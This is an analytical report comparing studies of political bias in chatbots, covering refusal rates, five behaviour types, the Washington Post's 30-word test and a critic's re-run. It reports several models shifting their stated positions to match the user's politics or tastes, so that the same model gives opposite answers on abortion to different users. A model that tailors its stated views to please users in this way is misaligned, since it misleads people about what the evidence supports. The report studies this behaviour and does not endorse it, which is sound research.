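Timoneda counts an answer that presents both sides without endorsing either as a refusal, so a refusal rate of 92 percent doesn't mean that Claude wouldn't discuss abortion. Gemma typically answered the first question with a long account of both sides, and after the requests for a direct answer it replied that the question had no objective answer.

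### Refusals on five topics

The table gives the percentage of answers that were refusals, with all three answers from each conversation pooled.

| Model | Abortion | Catalan independence | Climate change | Nazism | Pineapple on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 | 75 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
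| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 | 8 |

DeepSeek refused to answer on abortion more than twice as often as on Catalonia, so a model's refusal rate on one contested question does not reliably predict its rate on another.

Gemma's 16 percent on climate change combines very different rates for different users. It took a position in just over half of its answers to the two groups of climate sceptics and in at least 96 percent of its answers to everyone else. Grok answered the sceptics but changed what it said. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its first answers averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing, and its answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.78. In roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Answers to users who strongly accepted the science also averaged only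 8.35, so agreement with sceptics can't explain the whole drop.

A supplementary test on vaccine safety, graded by GPT-5.5 alone, produced a similar pattern. Gemma refused 47 percent of the time when the user was strongly sceptical of vaccines, and Grok's answers to moderately sceptical users averaged 3.71 out of 10. But on Nazism, the user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly got nearly the same condemnation as the neutral user.

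On pizza, where nothing is at stake, all six models took sides, and their answers moved strongly towards the user's taste. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, but a developer may not have chosen every detail of it, since training on some questions can affect how a model handles others. He also describes refusals on pizza as close to zero, but when the user first asked, Mistral refused 58 percent of the time and Gemma 27 percent. These figures are uncertain because the judges disagreed over joking replies.

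### Five types of model

Timoneda classifies a model's behaviour on a topic by which users get an answer and whether the position changes with the user.

| Type | Who gets an answer | Does the position follow the user? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engager | Most users | Yes | GPT-5.5 on abortion |
| Fixed position | Most users | No | GPT-5.5 on climate change |
| Abstainer | Almost nobody | No | Gemma on abortion |
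| Selective abstainer | Some groups far more than others | It may or may not | Claude on abortion |
| Conditional engager | Few users | Yes | DeepSeek on abortion |

The types have no exact cutoffs, and a model can change type between topics. On Catalan independence, Claude was an abstainer and DeepSeek was an engager. Scoring refusals at the midpoint would make an abstainer and a conditional engager look alike, just as the three assistants with a shared mean of 5 look alike.

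On abortion, the user's politics affected how often each model took a position, except Gemma, which never took one. The table compares the percentages for the two most extreme groups of users.

| Model | Strongly conservative users | Strongly liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 26 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9 | 31 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 5 |
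| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users (35 percent), but in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Some of the 48 answers favoured legal abortion and others favoured restrictions, so Claude wasn't simply agreeing with these users.

The other models' answers depended more clearly on the user's politics. On the abortion scale, where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5's average ran from 4.82 for strongly conservative users to 8.40 for strongly liberal ones. DeepSeek's ran from 0.09 to 8.21. Grok's ran from 0.07 to 4.05, so even strongly liberal users got answers that leaned towards restriction. Mistral's ran from 6.65 to 8.35 and stayed on the liberal side.

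### Sides taken before the question

A model can also take a side before the user asks for its view. In an unregistered exploratory analysis, Timoneda had the judges score the models' replies to the four messages in which users described their views on abortion. A reply that only acknowledged the user's view scored 5.

Gemma, which later refused every question about abortion, took a side in 86 percent of its replies to the strong liberals' third message. These replies averaged 7.03, on the side of legal abortion. Mistral took a side in 88 percent of its replies to the same users' summary of their views, yet it refused most of the direct questions that followed. Someone who discusses abortion with one of these models may therefore hear agreement well before asking a question that it declines to answer.

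Claude's replies scored close to 5 until strong conservatives summed up their position as a ban without exceptions. Its replies to that message averaged 2.97. Timoneda counts this as accommodation, but every reply argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Under the grading rules, a reply that supports a ban with an exception to save the mother's life scores 2 or 3 even though it disagrees with these users, so the low average doesn't show that Claude agreed with them.

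That exchange may help explain why Claude later answered strong conservatives more often. After arguing for exceptions, it may have been more likely to state a position. The experiment can't test this, because only the most conservative script demanded a total ban.

### Two versions of Grok

Timoneda had saved conversations from February 2026 in which Grok 3 went through the same abortion scripts. The table compares them with Grok 4.3's conversations from July, showing the percentage of answers that took a position and the average of those answers, as graded by GPT-5.5.

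| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23 | 9.2 | 29 | 4.4 |
| Moderately liberal | 29 | 5.1 | 15 | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0 | – | 7 | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13 | 1.9 | 33 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1 | 0.0 | 16 | 0.8 |

Grok 3 answered liberals more often than conservatives, and when it took a position, it gave both groups the answers they would prefer. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 did. It still gave conservatives the answers they would prefer, but no longer did so for strong liberals. With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, so an audit that reported only the average would show little change.

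The versions also differ in when they take a position. Across all five groups of users, Grok 3 took a position in about 1 percent of its answers to the first question, and Grok 4.3 did so in 13 percent. After the second request for a direct answer, the rates were 34 and 33 percent. A researcher who counted only first answers would therefore report that the newer version takes positions far more often, even though the rates are nearly the same by the last answer.

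The effect of pressing Grok 4.3 for an answer varied with the user's politics. Among moderate conservatives, the share who got a position rose from 14 percent at the first question to 62 percent after the second request. Among strong liberals, it fell from 34 to 30 percent.

The Grok 3 conversations weren't part of the registered plan, and they can't show why the behaviour changed. The new pattern fits xAI's stated wish to offer an alternative to assistants it considers too progressive, but it could also be a side effect of other changes in training.

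### Findings that rest on few answers

Grok 3 took a position only twice with strong conservatives, so its average of 0 for them is weak evidence. Many of the other averages on abortion also come from small samples, such as Mistral's average for strong conservatives, which comes from about 13 answers. Missing answers are also a problem because the conversations in which a model answers a conservative may differ from those in which it answers a liberal.

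Timoneda calculates extreme bounds by allowing each refused answer to have been anything on the scale. Under these bounds, the finding of accommodation holds for GPT-5.5 on both contested topics and for DeepSeek only on Catalan independence. It holds for no other model.

He also used a less extreme method devised by the economist David Lee. Mistral took a position in 31 percent of its answers to strong liberals and 9 percent of its answers to strong conservatives. Lee's method assumes that whenever Mistral would take a position with a conservative, it would also take one with an otherwise identical liberal. Under that assumption, about 70 percent of the positions it took with liberals have no conservative counterpart. He removed that share from the top of the positions given to liberals and calculated the gap between the two groups, then repeated the calculation with the same share removed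 from the bottom instead. If the assumption holds, the real gap lies between the two results.

The table gives the gap, in points, between strong liberals and strong conservatives in average position on abortion. A range that includes zero is consistent with no accommodation.

| Model | Lee's method | Extreme bounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5 to 3.7 | 1.5 to 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.8 to 8.4 | −6.3 to 9.5 |
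| Grok 4.3 | 3.3 to 4.6 | −7.7 to 8.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.2 to 2.2 | −7.1 to 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.4 to 4.6 | −8.0 to 8.1 |

DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral still show accommodation under Lee's method, although Mistral's result is fragile because its range starts at 0.02 once sampling error is included. For Mistral, the method also depends on the assumption that the model would have answered a liberal in every conversation where it answered a conservative. This is hard to verify, and a higher answer rate for liberals doesn't prove it.

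The data don't establish whether Claude's position on abortion changes with the user. The finding that Claude answers strong conservatives more often is much firmer, because refusals count as observations in that comparison. The difference remains statistically significant after accounting for the similarity between answers from the same conversation.

After the abortion questions, the users asked whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers moved in the same political direction as the user's view on abortion. The effect is clear with GPT-5.5 as the judge but not statistically significant with Claude, because Claude gave a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same score. Among Grok's answers that took a position, 16 of the 46 given to strong conservatives were a bare "Yes", compared with none of the 119 given to liberals.

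### Asking for an opinion and arguing for one

Timoneda's users follow a script, whereas Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a language model play the user and adapt to each reply. Most of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company whose own models are among the 13 tested. Their tool, llm-bias-bench, covers 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, such as "Abortion should be decriminalized in Brazil".

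Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who is undecided, in favour of the claim or against it. The tested model has five turns in each conversation. In direct probing, the user asks for the model's opinion and insists more strongly each time. In debate-style probing, the user never asks for an opinion. A user with a view argues for it with growing force, while an undecided one explores both sides and presses the model to weigh them. A judge labels the model's last response as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. A both-sides answer counts as neutral here, not as a refusal.

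Nogueira and colleagues compare the verdicts for all three users to distinguish an opinion the model holds from agreement with the user. The table shows some of the possible combinations.

| Undecided user | User in favour | User against | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Holds a position |
| Agrees | Agrees | Neutral | Leans towards a position |
| Neutral | Agrees | Disagrees | Mirrors the user |
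| Neutral | Disagrees | Agrees | Contradicts the user |
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Stays neutral |

The mirroring label depends only on the conversations with the two users who take a side. A model that states a view to an undecided user but abandons it whenever someone objects therefore gets the same label as a model that never had one. The totals for held positions also include leanings, so a model can count as holding a position even if it became neutral with a user who disagreed.

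The next table shows the percentage of the 38 topics on which selected models held a position or mirrored the user.

| Model | Held, direct | Held, debate | Mirrored, direct | Mirrored, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 61 | 5 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 55 | 61 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 55 | 24 | 37 |
| Grok 4.2 | 45 | 26 | 45 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 21 | 55 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 11 | 21 | 87 |
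| Mistral Large 3 | 21 | 11 | 79 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21 | 3 | 34 | 95 |

Across the 13 models, the median share of topics on which a model mirrored the user was 50 percent when the user asked and 79 percent when the user argued. Nogueira and colleagues say debate raises mirroring two to three times, but the ratio of these medians is about 1.6. Some models changed far more, while Kimi K2 mirrored the user less in debates.

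Six of the topics are matters of scientific consensus, so a model that holds a position on one of them isn't taking a stance on a contested question. Mistral Large 3 held a position on eight topics when asked directly, and four of those were scientific, including the shape of the Earth.

The label for a single topic is also unreliable. When the researchers repeated 148 conversations with the same settings, the verdict matched 79 percent of the time. Each label is based on three verdicts. If mismatches are independent, all three verdicts would repeat only about half the time, though some changes would leave the label the same. The totals across topics are more dependable.

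Claude looks much more opinionated in llm-bias-bench than in Timoneda's experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 held a position on more than half the topics in llm-bias-bench, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92 percent of the time on abortion in Timoneda's experiment. The two studies differ in model version, language and topics. They also differ in their conversations, since llm-bias-bench counts only the last of five responses, after the simulated user has had several chances to find an argument that works.

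### How often neutrality gave way

Nogueira and colleagues had the judge label every turn in a sample of conversations to track whether the models' positions changed. Of the 289 conversations with complete labels, only 31.5 percent kept the same verdict throughout. In 49 percent, the model began with neutrality or a refusal and ended by agreeing or disagreeing with the claim. Because the 289 include conversations in which the model took a side at once, the share that ended with the model taking a side must be higher among those that began with neutrality or a refusal.

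Undecided users who asked directly got a position in 96 percent of conversations by the fourth turn. In debate-style conversations, they got one only 8 percent of the time at first, and the share didn't catch up with that for direct questions until the fifth turn. The topics include settled science, so these figures cover more than contested questions.

For users who took a side, the model's verdict matched theirs in 22 percent of direct conversations at the first turn and 71 percent at the last. In debates, the figure rose from 41 to 78 percent. Not all of these matches are flattery, because a model with a fixed opinion will agree with half of a group that is evenly split. If *m* is the match rate in such a group, the share of cases in which the model would side with either user is at least

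2*m* − 1

so a match rate of 71 percent implies mirroring in at least 42 percent of cases, and 78 percent implies at least 56 percent. Both are rough estimates from a sample.

A separate experiment started with 55 model-topic pairs in which the model had stayed neutral in a debate-style conversation with an undecided user. When Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who argued for one side, the tested model ended on that side in 84 percent of conversations. A much weaker model playing the user succeeded in 77 percent. When the tested model had already shown a position and the user argued against it, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 71 percent of conversations and the weaker model in 59 percent.

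Nogueira and colleagues conclude that argument quality matters mainly when a model already has an opinion. The difference between strong and weak persuaders was 12 points when the model had an opinion and 6 points when it was neutral. But the neutral group had only 110 conversations per persuader, so sampling error could explain why the two differences vary. Some of the apparent persuasion may also be chance, since each model's starting position came from a single conversation and verdicts often change when a conversation is repeated.

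### Does pressure reveal a view or create one?

The dispute over forced-choice questions arises here too, because in Timoneda's second request the user says they don't need different points of view, which rules out the both-sides answer. A model that then takes a side may only be complying, but compliance alone doesn't explain which side it takes.

Conversations with undecided users are the best evidence that a model already has a preference. These users give the model no side to copy, yet nearly all of them got a position when they kept asking in Nogueira and colleagues' direct conversations. Pressing also doesn't always move a model towards the user's view. On climate change, Grok's answers moved 0.85 points closer to the scientific consensus with each of Timoneda's requests, with the user's views held constant. Asking for a straight answer may simply have removed some of the qualifications.

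On contested questions, the evidence more often points to accommodation. DeepSeek's averages of 0.09 and 8.21 on abortion can't both reflect one settled opinion. The models' answers about pizza also followed the user's taste, and those answers probably don't reveal a hidden preference for pineapple. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that supporting or opposing arguments from the user significantly changed models' stances, and even reversed them on some questions about punishment. Their stances barely changed on other claims, such as that governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public.

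Neutral answers can be just as unstable. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, o3-mini was the only model that stayed neutral on Kashmir when asked directly, but the study's four other prompting methods all moved it away from neutrality. Its neutral answer to one form of the question therefore isn't good evidence of settled neutrality, just as its answers when pressed may not reflect a settled opinion.

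Role play also makes stances harder to interpret, because a stance expressed in a scenario may belong to the character rather than the model. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that models rarely took a stance on plain political statements but became less neutral when placed in scenarios that unfolded over several turns. Qwen invented personal details for its role, and Grok and GPT sometimes took on religious personalities.

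A better experiment would include users who repeat the question politely, without demanding a direct answer. Neither Timoneda nor Nogueira and colleagues included such a group, so their results can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of asking again. Conversation length also matters. On Catalan independence, Claude took a position in 22 of 124 answers when the conversation opened with the question, but in only 10 of 713 after the user had talked about the topic first. It never took one with undecided users, so the longer conversation itself may have made Claude more reticent, whatever the user's politics.

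Until such an experiment exists, the safest evidence of a view is a position that a model keeps with supportive, opposed and undecided users, both when they ask and when they argue. In Nogueira and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 came close to this standard on same-sex marriage, which they supported in both kinds of conversation. GPT-5.4 also supported it when users asked for its opinion, but not when they argued.

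## Whether balanced answers hide a slant

An answer can describe both sides of a contested question, endorse neither and still favour one through the order in which it presents them, the space and evidence it gives each, its vocabulary, or what it leaves out. OpenAI counts some of these as asymmetric coverage. A researcher who records only whether an answer takes a stance will miss the slant, because a model that always answers this way has a stance-taking rate of 0 percent.

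The claim is about the text a user receives. A model could write balanced answers and still pick the same party's policy every time a user made it choose. Those choices would be evidence of a preference, but they wouldn't make the balanced answers slanted.

### A slanted answer that names both sides

Suppose a user asks whether states should keep the death penalty, and a model gives this invented answer:

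"Opponents of the death penalty point out that courts have sentenced innocent people to death and that nobody can undo an execution. They also note that it costs more than life imprisonment. Some supporters claim that murderers deserve to die. People disagree, and each state has to decide for itself."

Timoneda's rules would class this as a refusal, but it uses all five devices.

| Device | How the answer uses it |
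|---|---|
| Order | The case against comes first |
| Space | Opponents get 32 words and supporters get 8 |
| Evidence | Opponents get wrongful convictions and costs, while supporters get a bare assertion |
| Vocabulary | Opponents "point out" and "note", which presents their statements as facts, while "some supporters claim" |
| Omission | Deterrence and the families of victims don't appear |

Space is the easiest device to measure. Opponents get 32 of the 40 words about either side, or 80 percent. Order is just as easy to see, but one side has to come first, so it matters only if the same side comes first in many answers. Omission is the hardest to detect because nothing in the text marks it, so a researcher needs some idea of what a fuller answer would contain. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, the Alibaba model's answer arguing for abolition left out the same two arguments, but it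 was openly one-sided. Here the omission is harder to notice because the other side does appear.

Giving each side 20 words wouldn't be enough to make the answer fair, because the evidence and the verbs would still favour abolition.

### What a model says and how it says it

Bang, Chen, Lee and Fung make this distinction in the title of their 2024 paper, *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models: What Is Said and How It Is Said*. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* cites it as earlier work. Several later studies have examined aspects of how models say things.

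*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares the vocabulary of AI systems with that of Republican and Democratic legislators in the United States, a technique researchers had already used on news media. It combines this comparison with three other measures in an overall index, because critics can question the calibration of any single method. Comparing vocabulary could show that one model writes "death tax" where another writes "estate tax", even if neither endorses a policy. The comparison can't detect a missing argument, and it may count a party's phrase even when the model used it only to describe that party's view.

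An LLM judge can look for omissions directly. The judge in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares an assistant's responses to the same kind of prompt about two related topics, one associated with the left and one with the right. Its instructions list several devices:

- leaving out facts that support one side's account
- leaving out the background that a reader needs to understand an event
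- dwelling on one side's successes or the other's failures, such as a policy's costs without its benefits
- "nut-picking", which means choosing the most extreme or embarrassing examples from the opposing side

Pairing the topics makes omissions easier to find. If an assistant describes the costs and benefits of a left-wing policy but only the costs of a right-wing one, the first response shows that it could have included benefits in the second.

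Short explanations seem especially prone to selective evidence. In the yes-or-no test by Adas and colleagues, models explaining their answers on opinion topics tended to give arguments for the answer they chose and often ignored opposing views. This is less surprising than it would be in a both-sides answer, because the prompt asked the models to justify the side they had just taken.

A slant may also come from how the question is worded. *Framing the Narrative* tested nine models on survey questions and on versions worded to favour one side. On average, wording in favour of a position moved the models' stance 0.74 points towards it, while wording against the position moved their stance only 0.23 points away. The study's design can't show whether the models' existing politics caused this difference.

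### The Washington Post's 30-word test

In June 2026, The Washington Post published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), which tested how six models answered political questions. Schaul took the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study and told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without the first person. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained phrases supporting a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

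The table gives the percentages from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and the number of answers each implies for 30 questions.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (%) | Answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 21 |
| Gab's Arya | 50 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

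Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers and Claude in 57 percent. GPT-5.5 gave both sides in five answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on trans rights that The Decoder points out matched Elon Musk's position.

An answer counted as left-only whether it endorsed a left-leaning policy or just listed arguments for it, so these figures don't measure how often models took a stance. The instruction not to use the first person also ruled out "I think", so a model that took a side had to state its view as fact or imply it.

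The categories are too coarse to detect most slant in balanced answers. If the invented death penalty answer had been short enough for the test, the reporter would have recorded it as giving both sides, because one phrase from each side is enough. The Post's test therefore measures the extreme case, in which an answer omits one side completely.

The Post also asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, sort the answers. That model agreed with the reporter in 98 percent of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable. But repetition doesn't make up for having only 30 questions. If those 30 are treated as a sample of the political questions the Post might have asked, the Wilson interval is 63 to 90 percent for GPT-5.5's rate and 27 to 61 percent for Claude's.

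Gemini and GPT-5.5 were at opposite ends of the Post's results. Google's and OpenAI's models were also at opposite ends a year earlier, when the Polarization Research Lab asked Americans to rate slant. The agreement gives some support to the Post's method, although both tests used the same questions and nearly the same prompt.

OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't replicate Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic argued that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, since Claude normally has more space for context.

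### When quizzes and short answers disagree

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers to the Post contained only left-leaning arguments. Questionnaires had given very different results. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both the social and economic axes of the Political Compass, and its answers to the Pew Research Center's quiz put it in the group furthest to the right.

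Gab may have changed Arya between the two tests. Another possibility is that training a model to pick conservative options does little to change which arguments it produces in short written answers. Even within the quizzes, Arya's choices varied between repeated attempts on 42.5 percent of the questions.

The Brookings test found the reverse mismatch in Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The chatbot cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but its quiz answers were more liberal than conservative on both axes. When asked whether the public should fund independent broadcasters, it cited one article about public broadcasting and two about education. Classifying the chatbot by its sources would have given the opposite result from classifying it by its opinions, so one measure can't replace the other.

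### What the word limit did

A critic of the Post's method repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then relaxed the conditions step by step. The table shows the percentage of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80 | 43.3 |
| Re-run with the Post's prompt | Similar | 38.0 |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
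| Without any system prompt | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Without fringe questions as well | 15.8 | 0 |

Under the last set of conditions, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1 percent of its answers, and Claude did so in all of its answers. The re-run reproduced the Post's result under the Post's conditions, so OpenAI may have failed to replicate that result because it used different conditions.

A both-sides answer can fit within 30 words. The one on abortion in the first section of this report has 22, and Gemini included both sides nearly every time. But the limit forces models to leave things out, and GPT-5.5 and Claude often left out the right-leaning argument. A defender of the test could fairly say that this shows which arguments the models treat as essential. A critic could fairly reply that hardly anyone asks for political answers that short, so the result is weak evidence of how often real users get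 a one-sided answer.

The other instructions had an even larger effect on GPT-5.5. Removing them cut its left-only share from 62 to 34 percent, although none of them mentions politics. When the critic tested the sentences separately, "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter most after the word limit. Essays often argue for one side, so the word "essay" may have led the models to do the same. Results from versions of the sentence without the word fit this explanation. All these differences were within the margin of error, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

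If it is right, the answers that respondents rated in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study may also have been more one-sided than the models' usual ones, because that study used the same prompt as the Post's test, with a higher word limit.

### Which questions belong in the test

Finally, the critic excluded questions that set a mainstream position against a fringe one. The critic kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule removed a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, because most Republicans don't support the answer the Post treated as right-leaning.

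The re-run's percentages fit 150 answers per model before the critic removed 11 questions and 95 after, which would be 30 questions and then 19, each asked five times. If those counts are right, GPT-5.5 without a system prompt gave only left-leaning arguments in 51 answers, 36 of them to the removed questions. That is 65 percent of its answers to the removed questions and 16 percent of its answers to the rest. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to the removed questions.

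There is a good case for removing questions on which most people in both parties agree. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, saying that expansion could strengthen the US economy. The Post's method counts that as balance, but Fisher and colleagues might call it both-sidesism. A model that argues only against conquest is hardly showing a partisan slant if most people in both parties agree with it.

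The rule still has weaknesses. It selects questions by how popular the answers are, not by whether evidence can settle them. It would keep a factual question that divides the parties and drop a moral question on which one party has adopted the other's view. The 30 percent threshold is also a judgment call, and the critic chose it after the Post had published its results. With so few questions, moving two or three across the threshold could change the rates noticeably.

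The table also cannot show how much of the total fall is due to excluding questions, because the critic excluded them only after removing the system prompt. Under the Post's own prompt, GPT-5.5 might have given mostly left-only answers to the 19 remaining questions too.

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall that supplied the questions, describes its topics as mostly trade-offs between values that facts can't resolve. This doesn't contradict the critic, because a question can be entirely about values and still have an answer that most people in both parties accept.

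### Both sides present, one side preferred

The critic then had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, grade the answers on two finer measures. For the first, the models judged whether each answer preferred the left-leaning arguments or failed to give the right-leaning ones substantive consideration. For the second, they rated each answer's overall political position, taking into account the amount and quality of evidence, the framing, the hedges and concessions, and any recommendation. The table shows the results for the 19 remaining questions, in percent.

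| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives arguments from both sides | 81.1 | 100 |
| Shows some preference for the left | 72.6 | 29.5 |
| Gives the right no substantive consideration | 21.1 | 0 |
| Is left of centre overall | 67.4 | 15.8 |
| Is solidly left overall | 10.5 | 0 |

The first two rows answer the question of whether balanced answers can hide a slant. If *B* is the percentage of answers that give both sides and *L* is the percentage that prefer the left, the percentage that do both is at least

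*B* + *L* − 100

For GPT-5.5, at least 81.1 + 72.6 − 100, or 53.7 percent, of all answers both gave the two sides and preferred the left. By these judges' grading, at least about two thirds of GPT-5.5's two-sided answers still preferred the left. For Claude, every answer that preferred the left also gave both sides.

The models are 19 points apart on both-sides answers and 43 points apart on preference for the left, so counting only both-sides answers would understate the difference between them.

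Much of the preference was mild. Most of GPT-5.5's left-of-centre answers leaned only moderately left, and the judges found 81.1 percent of Claude's answers even-handed overall. The critic added this second, overall measure because a loaded question can make a centrist answer look partisan. One of the Post's questions was whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach or whether "academic freedom" should prevail. Many conservatives would say they support academic freedom, so an answer favouring it could count as preferring the left without being left-wing overall. On this stricter measure, GPT-5.5's figure falls by about 5 points, while Claude's falls by almost half.

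The figures rest on only 19 questions. If repeated answers to the same question added no information, the Wilson intervals for preferring the left would run from about 50 to 87 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 14 to 52 percent for Claude. The models probably do differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The grading is uncertain as well. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the 180 labels that the Post's reporter assigned, but those labels record only which sides appear in an answer. On the same coarse labels in the re-run, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 94 percent of Fable 5's judgments, and Fable 5 agreed with 85 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of Fable 5's disagreements were about answers where a slant could hide, because they mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. Fable 5 was more likely to label these answers as giving both sides.

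The critic had the models score each other for the finer grades and checked a random sample by hand. A panel of liberal and conservative readers would be a stronger check, particularly since each judge comes from a company whose model was being tested.

### When the evidence is unequal

Unequal coverage may reflect unequal evidence. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *The Road to MechaHitler* that language models usually summarise informed opinion fairly well on subjects such as climate and economic policy. He thinks Republicans regard an accurate summary as left-wing because they have taken positions that contradict informed opinion. The critic who re-ran the Post's test makes a milder argument. Most Republicans used to cite the ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, so a model that still cites it hasn't necessarily moved to the left.

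This argument is strong for settled questions of fact. The Decoder adds that on some of the Post's topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so demanding a balanced answer could push a model to play down facts or basic rights.

Evidence is a much weaker justification for uneven treatment on questions of value. In the invented answer on the death penalty, evidence could justify the sentence about costs, and it could justify giving deterrence little space if studies had found no effect. It couldn't justify leaving out the families of victims, or writing that opponents "note" while supporters "claim". No study can settle the argument that murderers deserve to die, so a model has no factual reason to present it more weakly than the opposing arguments.

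Westwood, Grimmer and Hall thought it unlikely that their respondents had mistaken facts for slant. Their topics were mostly about values, and Democrats and independents, as well as Republicans, saw a slant on many of them. This is reasonable evidence against Krugman's explanation for those topics, but it doesn't show how much of the slant on any one question is due to facts.

An experiment could separate the effect of evidence on a model's answers from the effect of party. A researcher could invent two policies, supply equally strong studies for each, and tell the model that Democrats support the first and Republicans the second. A second set of prompts would swap the parties. If a policy got more space or kinder wording whenever Democrats supported it, the evidence couldn't be the reason, because it would be the same in both sets.

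### Judges with a slant of their own

Another objection is that an LLM judge may share the slant it is supposed to detect. A judge that treats left-leaning wording as normal would rate a left-leaning answer as neutral, so the measured slant would be too small.

Available evidence suggests that the error can also go in the opposite direction. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models classified news articles by political leaning and often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. Their accuracy was higher on far-left articles (19.2 percent) than on far-right ones (2.0 percent), but very poor on both. If the judges in the re-run also mistook neutral text for left-leaning text, some answers they graded as preferring the left were neutral, and the 72.6 percent for GPT-5.5 is too high.

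Classifying a news article is a different task from comparing two arguments in one answer, and the judges in the re-run were newer models, so their errors could go in either direction. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude is more reliable than either model's own figure, provided the judges treated both models' answers alike.

People can test for slant without an LLM judge. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* compared how much liberals and conservatives approved of different answers to the same question. Its balanced answers gave one paragraph to each side. Averaged across issues, both groups approved of these answers less than 10 percent less than answers that argued only for their own side. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than about 2 percent.

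The models' ordinary answers did worse than the balanced ones. Some lost approval on both sides, and most lost more among conservatives than among liberals. This is good evidence that the ordinary answers come across as left-leaning, because the balanced answers satisfied both groups about equally on the same issues.

Some readers objected to the balanced answers for including the other side at all, which caused large drops in approval on certain issues. A low rating from one group therefore isn't enough to show that an answer was slanted against it.

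### Who decides what counts as left

Every figure in the Post's test depends on someone deciding which arguments are left-leaning. The college question shows how that decision can go wrong. The decision can also become outdated. If a party changes its position on tariffs and a model keeps giving the same answer, that answer moves from one column to the other.

Public opinion isn't a neutral reference point either. The Post noted that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, although most Americans have supported it for decades. The two models departed from majority opinion in one country, but people in countries that have abolished the death penalty use the same models and might think the majority American view is the one that needs explaining.

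*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) takes this objection further, concluding that political bias has no good definition. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the true value. Political bias would then be the difference between an answer and a neutral one, but nobody has a good definition of neutral.

The objection is serious for claims about how far a model is from the centre, but less serious for comparisons. A researcher doesn't need to locate the centre to say that GPT-5.5 gave right-leaning arguments less consideration than Claude did on the same 19 questions, or that a model describes one party's policy through its benefits and the other's through its costs. The researcher still has to decide which policies make a fair pair, but that is a narrower decision than defining neutrality.

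### Whether declining is itself a position

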